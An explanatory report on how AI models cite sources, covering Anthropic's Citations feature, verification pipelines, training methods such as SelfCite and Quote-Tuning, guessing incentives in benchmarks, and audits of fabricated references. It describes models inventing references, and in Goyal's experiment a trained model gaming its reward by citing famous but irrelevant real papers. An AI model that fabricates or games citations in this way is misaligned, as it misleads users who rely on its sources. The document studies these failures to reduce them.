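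1. The developer sends one or more documents with the question. Anthropic's software splits the documents into sentences, or uses passages that the developer has already marked out.
2. Claude writes its answer and attaches a marker to each claim it draws from the documents. The marker points to one sentence or a run of consecutive sentences.
3. A program reads the markers, removes them from the text, and adds the cited words, the document's title and their exact location.

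Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Citations*, uses a two-sentence document as an example: "The grass is green. The sky is blue." If Claude answers that the sky is blue, the software returns the second sentence as the cited text and gives its position as characters 20 to 36. For a PDF, it gives the page number instead. Claude does not write the title, quotation or position, so it cannot get them wrong.

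WebGPT and GopherCite had also tied claims to quotations, but their models had to write out each quotation, whereas a model using Citations only has to choose a passage.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* says that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantees that quotations are not fabricated, but not that the cited passage supports the claim or that every claim has a citation. Anthropic tells developers who extract data with the feature to check for missing citations themselves.

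An answer with a valid citation can still lack context, as in Willison's first test. He gave Claude a blog post about the language models of 2024 and asked for the main trends. Claude answered that 18 organizations now had models that ranked higher than the original GPT-4. The cited passage says so, but specifies that the ranking came from one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, a detail Claude left out. The passage also begins "I’m relieved that this has changed completely", and a reader would have to open the post to learn what "this" refers to. The claim was nearly right, but a strict rater might still fail it for the missing context.

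Claude can cite only text, so it cannot cite a chart or a scanned page without extracted text. Developers also have to find the documents, and a poor search leads to well-formed citations of the wrong material.

The published evidence that Citations improved accuracy comes from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic (2025) reported in its launch announcement that the feature beat most systems developers had built themselves, raising "recall accuracy" by up to 15% in internal tests. The chief executive of Endex, which makes software for financial firms, said Citations had cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%". A program that fills in every reference would plausibly bring both to zero. But the figure combines the two problems, and Endex did not say how many answers it had checked or whether the cited passages supported the claims.

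Thomson Reuters adopted the feature for CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers and tax professionals. Its head of product said the company had first built its own citation system, which was "really hard to build and maintain". Valid pointers would not have prevented most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found in the company's Westlaw tool, which often retrieved relevant cases and then misread them.

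The feature adds little to the cost of sending the document. Anthropic does not charge for the quoted text that the program fills in, but the extra instructions and splitting the document into sentences add some input. *New Anthropic API Aims for Higher AI Accuracy* put the price of using a 100-page document as a source at about 30 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 8 cents with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

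### Rules for Claude's web search

Anthropic's own apps also use instructions to control how Claude cites web pages. The company does not publish these, but Willison (2025) reviewed a leaked copy from May 2025 in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. He counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for the search tool. If Claude was not confident about a statement's source, it was to omit the source "rather than making up an attribution".

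This rule depends on Claude being less confident about invented sources than about real ones, though it does not require Claude to be certain. Agrawal and colleagues had found that models contain some information that distinguishes the two, but that it is only partly reliable. Willison suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model did before its makers told it not to. On that reading, Claude had been inventing sources even with a search tool.

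Claude was instructed to answer from its own knowledge for stable information, such as historical events, and to search for recent or changing information. It was to use its tools two to four times for a simple comparison and ten or more times for a report. Searching less saves time and money. But if a user asks about the causes of a nineteenth-century war and Claude answers without searching, any book it recommends comes from memory, and the only protection against an invented one is the rule against made-up attributions.

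To protect copyright, other rules limited Claude to one quotation from its sources per response, and it had to be shorter than 15 words. By contrast, the essay *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* proposes that each answer lead with an exact quotation, long enough for readers to judge its meaning, and a link that opens the full document at the highlighted passage. A small, cheap model would confirm that the quotation matches the source, and the answer would label any inferences.

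A commenter on the essay pointed out the 15-word limit, and the author said this explained why getting Claude to follow the plan had taken so much rewriting. Another commenter objected that the approach works only when somebody has already stated the fact clearly, whereas people often want a model to explain or combine things. The author agreed that this is most of what people want, and suggested having the model write its explanation and then check each claim against the sources. That is harder than matching a quotation, because a person or a model has to judge whether the claim follows from the source.

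Outsiders still cannot see the current rules. In September 2026, Willison reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Claude Fable 5.1 had listed "web search and citation guidelines" among instructions missing from the published prompt. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the earlier leak.

### One claim from search to correction

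A developer can combine most of these techniques, as in the pipeline below, which does not describe any one product. It starts when a user asks how often the nostrils switch during sleep. It uses the passage from the RARR example, whose second sentence gives an average of about two hours "according to a small 2016 study".

1. The model writes a search query, "how often do nostrils switch". Searching keeps it from answering purely from memory. But the query has lost the word "sleep", and the later steps can use only what this search finds. The model might also have decided not to search at all.
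2. A search program finds web pages, cuts them into passages and keeps the most relevant ones. All of these sources exist, so the model has no need to invent any. But a relevant page may be unreliable, and the page that would have answered the question, perhaps a study of people asleep, may not be among the results.
3. The program numbers the passages. The model writes "When you sleep, your nostrils switch about every two hours" and adds the number of a passage, which a program replaces with the page's title and address. This prevents fabricated citations, and corrupted ones too if the search program has stored the right details. The model can still choose the wrong passage or give no number.
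4. The model also quotes the passage, and a program confirms that the words "the congestion pattern switches about every 2 hours" appear in it. If the model had changed the 2 to a 3, the program would have rejected the quotation. But the model has left out "On average" at the start of the sentence and the small study at the end, so the reader gets an exact quotation that sounds more certain than its source.
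5. A second model reads the claim and the whole passage, and decides whether the passage supports the claim. It should answer no, because the passage does not mention sleep. None of the earlier steps could have caught this. The second model can make mistakes of its own, however, and if the article has misreported the study, the second model will accept a claim that repeats the error.
6. The system returns the claim to the first model with the reason for the rejection. The model can delete the claim, search again with the word "sleep", or write that the nostrils switch about every two hours on average, according to one small study. The last option is accurate but does not quite answer the question. Any new wording has to go back through the fourth and fifth steps, because an edit can introduce a new error.

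The fifth step is the least certain. The automatic judge in ALCE agreed with human raters about 85% of the time on whether the cited passages supported a sentence. Suppose a draft has 100 cited claims, 20 of them unsupported, and the checker is right 85% of the time about both kinds. Deleting everything the checker rejects would remove 17 unsupported claims and 12 supported ones, leaving 71 claims, 3 of them unsupported. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 20% to about 4%. A lawyer would probably accept losing 12 supported claims, but someone who wants a broad survey might not.

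Those figures depend on the checker's mistakes being spread evenly. In practice, the unsupported claims that remain are likely to be the hardest to spot, such as the one about sleep, where most of the sentence matches the passage. If the writer and the checker are copies of the same model, they may also misread a passage in the same way.

The pipeline has no step for judging the source itself. A developer can limit the search to a trusted collection, as the legal research companies did, or tell the model to prefer original documents. *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* suggests that when the stakes are high, a stronger model should also look for evidence that supports or contradicts the claim. The builders of WebGPT and GopherCite had proposed something similar. This extra check would help when a source is wrong and others have corrected it, but each claim would need several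 more searches.

### Research agents

A research agent can recover from a bad query, unlike a pipeline that searches only once, because it reads the results of one search before deciding on the next. If the first results in the nostril example did not cover sleep, the agent could add that word to the query and search again. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the Research feature in Claude. A lead agent plans the work and divides it among subagents, which are further copies of a model. The subagents search at the same time and send condensed findings back. The lead agent decides whether it needs more, and writes a report when it has enough.

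The system then passes the report and the documents to a separate "CitationAgent", which searches the documents for the places each citation should point to. A model with only this task can focus on comparing finished sentences with their sources. But the report is already written, so the agent looks for passages that match it, much as GopherCite looked for a quotation after writing its claim.

The lead agent works from findings condensed by subagents, and a subagent could drop a qualification, such as the small size of a study, before the lead agent begins to write. The citation agent may then find a passage that matches the claim except for the missing qualification. Anthropic writes that the citation step ensures proper attribution for all claims, but it describes the agent as finding locations for citations, not as deleting or rewriting claims that lack support. A developer who wanted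 a step to revise such claims would have to add it.

Anthropic has better evidence that such a team finds more information. On its internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its members and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed. Anthropic did not report how often the citations supported the answers.

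During development, Anthropic had a model score each report on criteria that included whether the claims matched the sources, whether the cited sources matched the claims, and whether the sources were good. Human testers noticed a problem that these automated tests had missed. Early versions consistently chose content farms (sites that publish pages designed to rank highly in search results) over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic says that adding advice on source quality to the prompts "helped resolve this issue". A content farm can fully support the claim it is cited for, so a developer who measured only support would not have found the problem.

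Most of the benefit comes from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. In its data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many. At the same price per token, their costs would rise by the same multiples.

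Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic added guidelines to the prompts that called for one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison. Even a comparison can therefore take 20 to 60 calls. Running the searches in parallel reduced the time for complex questions by up to 90%, but the user still waits minutes for a report, and parallel searches use as many tokens as consecutive ones.

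Willison (2025) had doubted that such teams were worth the trouble, since one careful prompt to a strong model could usually do something useful. He wrote that Anthropic's account changed his mind. Anthropic recommends such teams only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost. Checking a court filing would qualify, since citing a single false case can cost a firm thousands of dollars. A single search and a support check would probably be enough for a question about nostrils.

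## Training models to cite what they have read and to admit what they do not know, 2022 to 2026

A harness can guarantee that a cited passage exists, but the model still chooses which passage to cite, and when it has no documents it writes references from memory. Further training can change both behaviors. OpenAI and DeepMind had trained WebGPT and GopherCite on tens of thousands of human judgments, which were slow and expensive to collect. Later researchers mostly looked for rewards that a program can calculate.

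Training methods from 2022 to 2026 had two aims. One was to make a model cite the right part of the documents in its input. The other was to make it invent less when it has no documents, either by getting more facts right or by admitting that it does not know. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since a model that picks passages perfectly may still make up a reading list when given none.

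### Removing the cited text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, improved a model's citations of numbered sentences in long documents without asking anyone to label good and bad ones. They reasoned that a good citation is both necessary and sufficient for the statement it supports. If a program deletes the cited sentences from the document, the model should become much less likely to write the statement. If the program deletes everything else, the model should remain about as likely to write it. The model's own probabilities measure both effects:

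**necessity = log P(statement | whole document) − log P(statement | document without the cited sentences)**

**sufficiency = log P(statement | cited sentences alone) − log P(statement | whole document)**

The reward is the sum of the two, in which the whole-document terms cancel:

**reward = log P(statement | cited sentences alone) − log P(statement | document without the cited sentences)**

Suppose an article gives George Harrison's date of birth in sentence 4 and the release date of *Wonderwall Music* in sentence 9, and the model writes that he was 25 when the album came out. The model gives this statement a probability of 0.20 given the whole article, 0.18 given only those two sentences, and 0.002 given the article without them. Citing both sentences scores the natural logarithm of 0.18 ÷ 0.002, or about 4.5. Citing only sentence 4 scores almost nothing, because the model cannot work out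 his age from that sentence alone or from the article without it.

Citing the entire article would score log(0.20 ÷ 0.002), or about 4.6, slightly more than citing the right two sentences. The reward does little to discourage citing unnecessary text, so Chuang and colleagues ruled out citations of more than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence.

They used the reward in two ways. The simpler was to have the model write ten candidate citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model on pairs of its original citation and the better one, using a variant of direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text and needs no separate reward model.

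Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers had already trained to cite. The table shows its citation F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, averaged over five sets of questions about long documents, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Before SelfCite | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations, no training | 77.5 |
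| After training, first citation | 77.9 |
| After training, best of ten | 79.1 |

The full gain is 5.3 points, and training alone accounts for 4.1 of them. A developer can therefore do most of the selection once, during training, instead of repeating it for every answer. The answers were about as correct as before.

With only a prompt and an example, GPT-4o scored 65.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 67.2. Even before SelfCite training, the much smaller LongCite-8B scored higher than both because its developers had trained it on data produced with commercial models. When Chuang and colleagues replaced that data with 11,000 automatically generated examples, the final score after SelfCite training was 71.5.

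The training could also teach the model to cite more text instead of choosing it more carefully, because the better citations tended to be slightly longer. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to rejected citations that were shorter than the better ones. Training raised F1 on one question set from 64.1 to 71.5 with this correction, but lowered it to 60.5 without it. Using 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000 removed nearly all of the gain.

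SelfCite partly addresses a concern about GopherCite, which could write a claim from memory and then find a quotation to match. It rewards the model for citing the sentences that influenced its statement, but these are not always the sentences that support it. If the model misreads a sentence, deleting that sentence will make the mistaken statement less likely, so citing it still receives a high reward. If the model already knows a fact from pretraining, deleting the supporting sentence may hardly change the statement's probability, so a good citation receives little reward.

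### Labelling how a source supports a statement

A citation is easier to check if the reader knows whether to look for the same words or for the premises of an argument. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label each supporting sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference. A quotation copies or closely paraphrases the source, a compression summarizes it, and an inference states a conclusion that follows from it. For example, Harrison's age when his album was released would be an inference from his birth date and the release date.

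Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o propose labels for existing answers, which human experts then checked. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate 12,540 of the labelled answers. They then used reinforcement learning on another 5,256, rewarding the model for resembling the reference answer and for matching its labels.

A label counted as correct only if it named the same document, sentence and relation as the reference. Training by imitation raised GenProve's F1 from 32.5 to 50.5, and reinforcement learning added only 0.7 points, to reach 51.2. The best of the 14 other models, GLM-4.5, scored 44.6. GenProve had an advantage because it had learned the labelling conventions from similar examples, while the other models had only instructions. GPT-5 scored 17.9, but this is not the share of its evidence that was relevant, because a relevant sentence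 still counted as wrong if its relation label differed from the reference.

Most of the models that Wei and colleagues tested labelled quotations well but struggled with inferences. The experiments also showed a conflict between citing well and answering well. When the researchers rewarded only the labels, F1 rose to 60.3, but the answers resembled the reference answers much less.

### Quoting from memory

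Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried to make a model's answers checkable without giving it any documents. Their method, Quote-Tuning, trains the model to quote passages of Wikipedia that it memorized during pretraining. A program samples several answers to a question and measures the share of each answer's 25-character sequences that appear in Wikipedia. It then pairs answers of similar length, and direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer the one in each pair that quotes more.

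This share rose from 34.9% to 54.5% for a Llama 2 chat model answering questions people had typed into Google, and from 25.7% to 59.2% for a base version of Llama 2 continuing Wikipedia passages. When asked who had won the Most Valuable Player award in American professional basketball most often, the chat model originally named LeBron James. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and said, in Wikipedia's words, that he had won it "a record six times".

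The trained model does not name the article it is quoting, so another program has to find it. The score also treats many short matches the same as a few long ones, and a match of 25 characters is only four or five words. A false sentence can contain several true fragments of that length. Still, on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which GopherCite had done poorly, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%. The share of informative answers fell slightly, from 92.0% to 89.5%, and Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model declined to answer more often.

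### Training on checked facts

Pretraining does little to reward a model for committing to a well-supported answer. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. A model that always wrote "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right, but pretraining would penalize it heavily whenever the training text used other words. It would penalize a model less for spreading its probability over many phrasings and many cities, most of them wrong.

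Tian and colleagues used preference training to change this, without human labels:

1. The model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions.
2. GPT-3.5 split each text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
3. A program scored every claim. In one version of the method, a small model checked the claim against Wikipedia. In the other, GPT-3.5 turned the claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers in the largest matching group. If 18 of the 20 answers were "cello", the score was 0.9.
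4. For each pair of texts on the same subject, the one with the higher average score became the preferred one for direct preference optimization.

For biographies by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the results per biography were:

| Version | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
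| Trained on the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

The Wikipedia version's error rate was 58% lower than the chat version's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions, but the two versions started from different training. Tian and colleagues also applied the Wikipedia method to the chat version, which raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 75% to 83%. This improvement is smaller, but it is a fairer measure of the method's effect. Human checkers confirmed a large gain in a separate comparison using the older Llama 1.

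Like Agrawal and colleagues' test for invented references, the confidence method relies on consistent answers, but it uses them to train the model instead of to check its output. It should have the same weakness, because a reward for consistency would also encourage an invention that the model repeats every time. Tian and colleagues tested biographies and medical answers but not references, so any benefit for citations is an extrapolation.

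### Training to abstain

A model can make a longer answer more accurate by leaving out doubtful facts, without saying "I don't know". It cannot do this when the user asks for a single fact, so researchers have also trained models to decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues describe 2023 work by Yang and others, who built preference pairs that favour an answer when the model has the relevant knowledge and abstention when it does not.

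A later method, TruthRL (2025), uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for truthful answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Goyal reports in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that it reduced hallucination on short factual questions, but also cites research that found reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning can make models hallucinate more.

These methods depend on the model having some information about what it knows, and further training can disrupt that information. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that a model's hallucination rate may fall at first and then rise during fine-tuning on new facts.

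### A reward for references that exist

Goyal's own study is the most direct attempt to train away fabricated references, but it is a small course experiment by one Stanford student. Goyal trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up every reference in Crossref and OpenAlex, two large indexes of scholarly works, and calculated a reward:

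**reward = (verified references − 2 × unverified references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × (share of sentences with no citation)**

An answer with no references received a reward of −1. If every sentence had a citation and the program verified two of eight references, the reward was (2 − 12) ÷ 8, or −1.25.

Goyal trained the model on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of references that failed verification fell from 85.5% to 76.7% before rising slightly as training continued. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, without this training, did better, at 68.5%, presumably because it had memorized more papers. In a separate check, the verification program failed to recognize about 7.7% of real references, so some of the references that failed were not fabricated.

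After training, the model attached a DOI to 14% of its references, down from 54%, so it more often left out the detail that models most readily invent. It also mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose articles are widely cited, in 89 places, up from 68. But Goyal rewarded the model only for citing papers that exist, and on narrow topics it sometimes cited a famous paper instead of a relevant one. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it tended to cite better-known studies of cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Training had replaced some fabricated citations with real ones that did not support the claim, which are harder for a program to detect.

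The reward also gave the model an incentive to cite nothing, which Goyal had meant to remove. Ignoring the small term for uncited sentences, an answer without references scores −1, and an answer with references scores higher only if more than a third of them pass verification. The model's best average was −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing, but it never learned to do that and kept giving between seven and eight references per answer. Abstaining might have been better for a model this unreliable, but training a model to abstain requires deliberately setting the scores for citing and not citing.

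### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

OpenAI made a similar argument about the tests used across the industry. The statistical bound on errors after pretraining explains where some false statements come from, but not why later training fails to remove them. In OpenAI's September 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues attribute this failure to scoring that counts only right answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing.

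They illustrate this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and with results from GPT-5's system card, the testing and safety report published with the model.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracts *c* points, the average scores are 0.24 − 0.75*c* for o4-mini and 0.22 − 0.26*c* for gpt-5-thinking-mini. They are equal when 0.49*c* = 0.02, which makes *c* about 0.041. With any larger penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

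Of all the questions, the newer model declined 52% and answered 22% correctly. If o4-mini had declined as many at random, it would have answered only about 12% correctly. The newer model therefore either was better at identifying which questions it could answer or could answer more questions correctly to begin with. Even so, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before answering. If its answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Answering therefore pays when:

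**p > c ÷ (1 + c)**

The penalty of 0.041 that reverses the ranking is too small to make a model cautious, since guessing would still raise its expected score at 4% confidence. With a penalty of one point per error, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. A threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues' paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) If a user would rather go without three real references than receive one fake, the model should give a reference only when it is more than 75% sure that the work exists.

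Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state such a threshold in their instructions, as some school exams do when they deduct marks for wrong answers. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's expected score whenever the search does not find the answer.

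This argument explains why a developer might train a model to guess, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. TruthRL is more direct evidence that rewards can change how often a model hallucinates. It is harder to test whether changing public rankings would lead companies to alter their training.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

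One widely watched ranking did begin to penalize wrong answers. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. By the formula above, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure.

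The test also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, so it does not measure how often a user will see a wrong answer. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. Another model answers 20 correctly, gets 16 wrong and declines 64, so its rate is 16 ÷ 80, or 20%. The first model's rate is four times as high, but it gives half as many wrong answers.

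A very accurate model can also have a high hallucination rate because the questions it misses are the hardest, and it may have learned plausible wrong answers to them. Attempting more questions has a similar effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured until then, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had 65.4% and 63.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions missed shows that the newer model answered about 24% of all questions wrongly and the older one 22%. Subtracting these from the accuracy figures gives both models a net score of about 43.

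In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, so scores since then are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, came third at 8%.

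A model that small cannot have memorized nearly as much as the leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) had found in June that accuracy on the test rose strongly with size among models whose parameters are public. The low hallucination rate makes more sense given Kalai and colleagues' point that it may be easier for a small model to detect its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, while one with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A low hallucination rate is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy figure.

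According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on the AA-Omniscience benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. Accuracy still counts for more, but wrong guesses can now lower a model's overall score.

### What companies disclose about their own models

OpenAI's figures for its next generation of models show how much a reported error rate can depend on how the company measures it. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, published in early September 2026. Several early copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 that afternoon, the figures were 2% and 9.4%. The reported reduction had grown from about two-thirds to almost four-fifths, with no change to either model's name or description.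 OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance", and later changed the metric again.

In an outside test, AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured a fall, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, with both models at their highest reasoning settings and no loss of accuracy. The 51% is consistent with OpenAI's much lower 2%, because Artificial Analysis uses difficult questions and excludes right answers from the denominator. Neither AA-Omniscience nor SimpleQA measures how often a model invents references, so a better score on either is only indirect evidence that the model's citations have improved.

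The causes of these improvements are much less clear than those in the academic experiments. Chuang, Wei, Zhang, Tian and Goyal all describe their training data and rewards, and compare their models before and after training. OpenAI reports in its post on hallucination that gpt-5-thinking-mini declines to answer far more often than o4-mini, but does not name the change in training responsible. Training with a reward for abstention and a more general improvement in reasoning are both plausible explanations.

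If Astra was at least as accurate as the older model and its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%, then it must have correctly answered, partially answered or refused many questions that the older model would have answered wrongly. OpenAI could have achieved this by penalizing wrong answers during training, by using more reliable training data, or by having the model check its reasoning before it replied, but the scores alone don't show which.

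## How often references were still wrong in tests of 2025 and 2026

Several teams tested models' references directly in 2025 and 2026 and found error rates from below 1% to 95%. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but much of it depends on what the models could use (memory, web search or a bibliographic database) and what the researchers counted as an error.

### References from memory

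In June 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations. Their paper in *JMIR Mental Health*, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, covers three disorders, with a general overview and a specialized review of digital treatments for each. Like Walters and Wilder, they counted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched a publication.

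GPT-4o gave 176 references, and 35 of them (19.9%) did not exist. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45.4%) contained errors, most often in the DOI. The other 77, or 44% of the total, were real and correct.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialized review | Real ones without errors, general | Real ones without errors, specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 26 of 34 | 15 of 30 |
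| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 13 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 21 | 7 of 13 |

GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, the best-known of the three, and 28% to 29% on the other two. The effect of a specialized prompt is less clear. It went with many more inventions for binge eating disorder but somewhat fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o wrote only one review per prompt, so a single bad draft could produce a difference of this size. (The paper's abstract says that 20 of the 34 real references on body dysmorphic disorder were accurate, but the table gives 10.)

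Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references, 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a working DOI did not prove that a reference existed. It is unclear from the published methods whether GPT-4o could search the web, though errors like these are typical of a model generating references without search.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models through their APIs, without search, and collected 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing. A program looked for each reference in three large indexes and scored the best match out of 100:

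**match score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement**

Title similarity is the number of words that two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both titles combined. Naser counted a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80. Hallucination rates under this rule ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

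The rule is strict enough to count a reference as hallucinated even when a reader could probably find the paper. If a model gives the right authors and year but gets two words of an eight-word title wrong, the two titles share six of ten different words. The reference scores 36 for the title and 20 each for the authors and year, and the total of 76 is below the cut-off of 80. With a cut-off of 65, the models' rates ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the rate for all ten together fell from 42% to 17%. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between the two cut-offs, and it found 71 of them. The lower rates are therefore a better guide to fabrication, since the higher ones include many corrupted citations of real papers. Only 6% of the references below 80 had almost no resemblance to any indexed work.

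Agreement between models was a useful filter. The program matched a title to a real work 16.5% of the time when only one model gave it, and 95.6% of the time when three or more did. Agrawal and colleagues had used the same idea when they asked one model repeatedly about a title's authors. The filter needs no database, but it would also discard real papers that only one model gave.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if no title in the databases or on the web was at least 90% similar to its title, compared letter by letter. They didn't check the authors or year, so a reference with the right title passed even if those were wrong. The share of invalid references was 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5, 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94.9% for Tencent's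 Hunyuan-A13B.

These rates come from a prompt that required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and prohibited apologies and empty lists, so a model that could recall only seven real papers had to invent the rest or break the instructions. Xu and colleagues describe their results as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of the rates in ordinary use.

Xu and colleagues turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning in half of the *GhostCite* runs. The average error rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence against search, because the settings came from a company that resells access to many models, and Xu and colleagues caution that they may not match each developer's own search system. The prompt also told the models to answer "based on your knowledge", which may have discouraged them from searching.

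Two models appear in both audits. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 28.9% in Naser's audit (with the cut-off at 80) and 14.2% in *GhostCite*, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had 33.5% and 45.8%. Since one rate is lower in *GhostCite* and the other higher, one audit being stricter cannot alone explain the gap. The subjects and prompts must have suited the two models differently.

Both audits found that recent work is harder to cite from memory. In *GhostCite*, the share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. All ten of Naser's models did worse when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones. Naser's overall rates for this comparison, 74.1% and 55.0%, are both above the 42% for the whole audit, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

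### How strictly the user asks

Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) varied how strictly they asked for references. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents, and a program checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents written under stricter demands had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such demands more often contained unsupported claims about concepts.

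The thirty-six documents average nine per system, and fewer per system for each kind of prompt. References in the same document also tend to be right or wrong together, because they share a topic and a draft. If a system wrote three documents under one prompt, one bad document could change its error rate for that prompt by a third. A sample like this can suggest the direction of an effect, but it cannot show the effect's size or rank the four systems. Some of the products can also search the web, so the results do not measure memory alone.

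The direction is plausible, since a model told to cite every claim cannot leave out a reference it is unsure of. But asking for fewer citations helps little, because it leaves the reader with claims that have no source to check.

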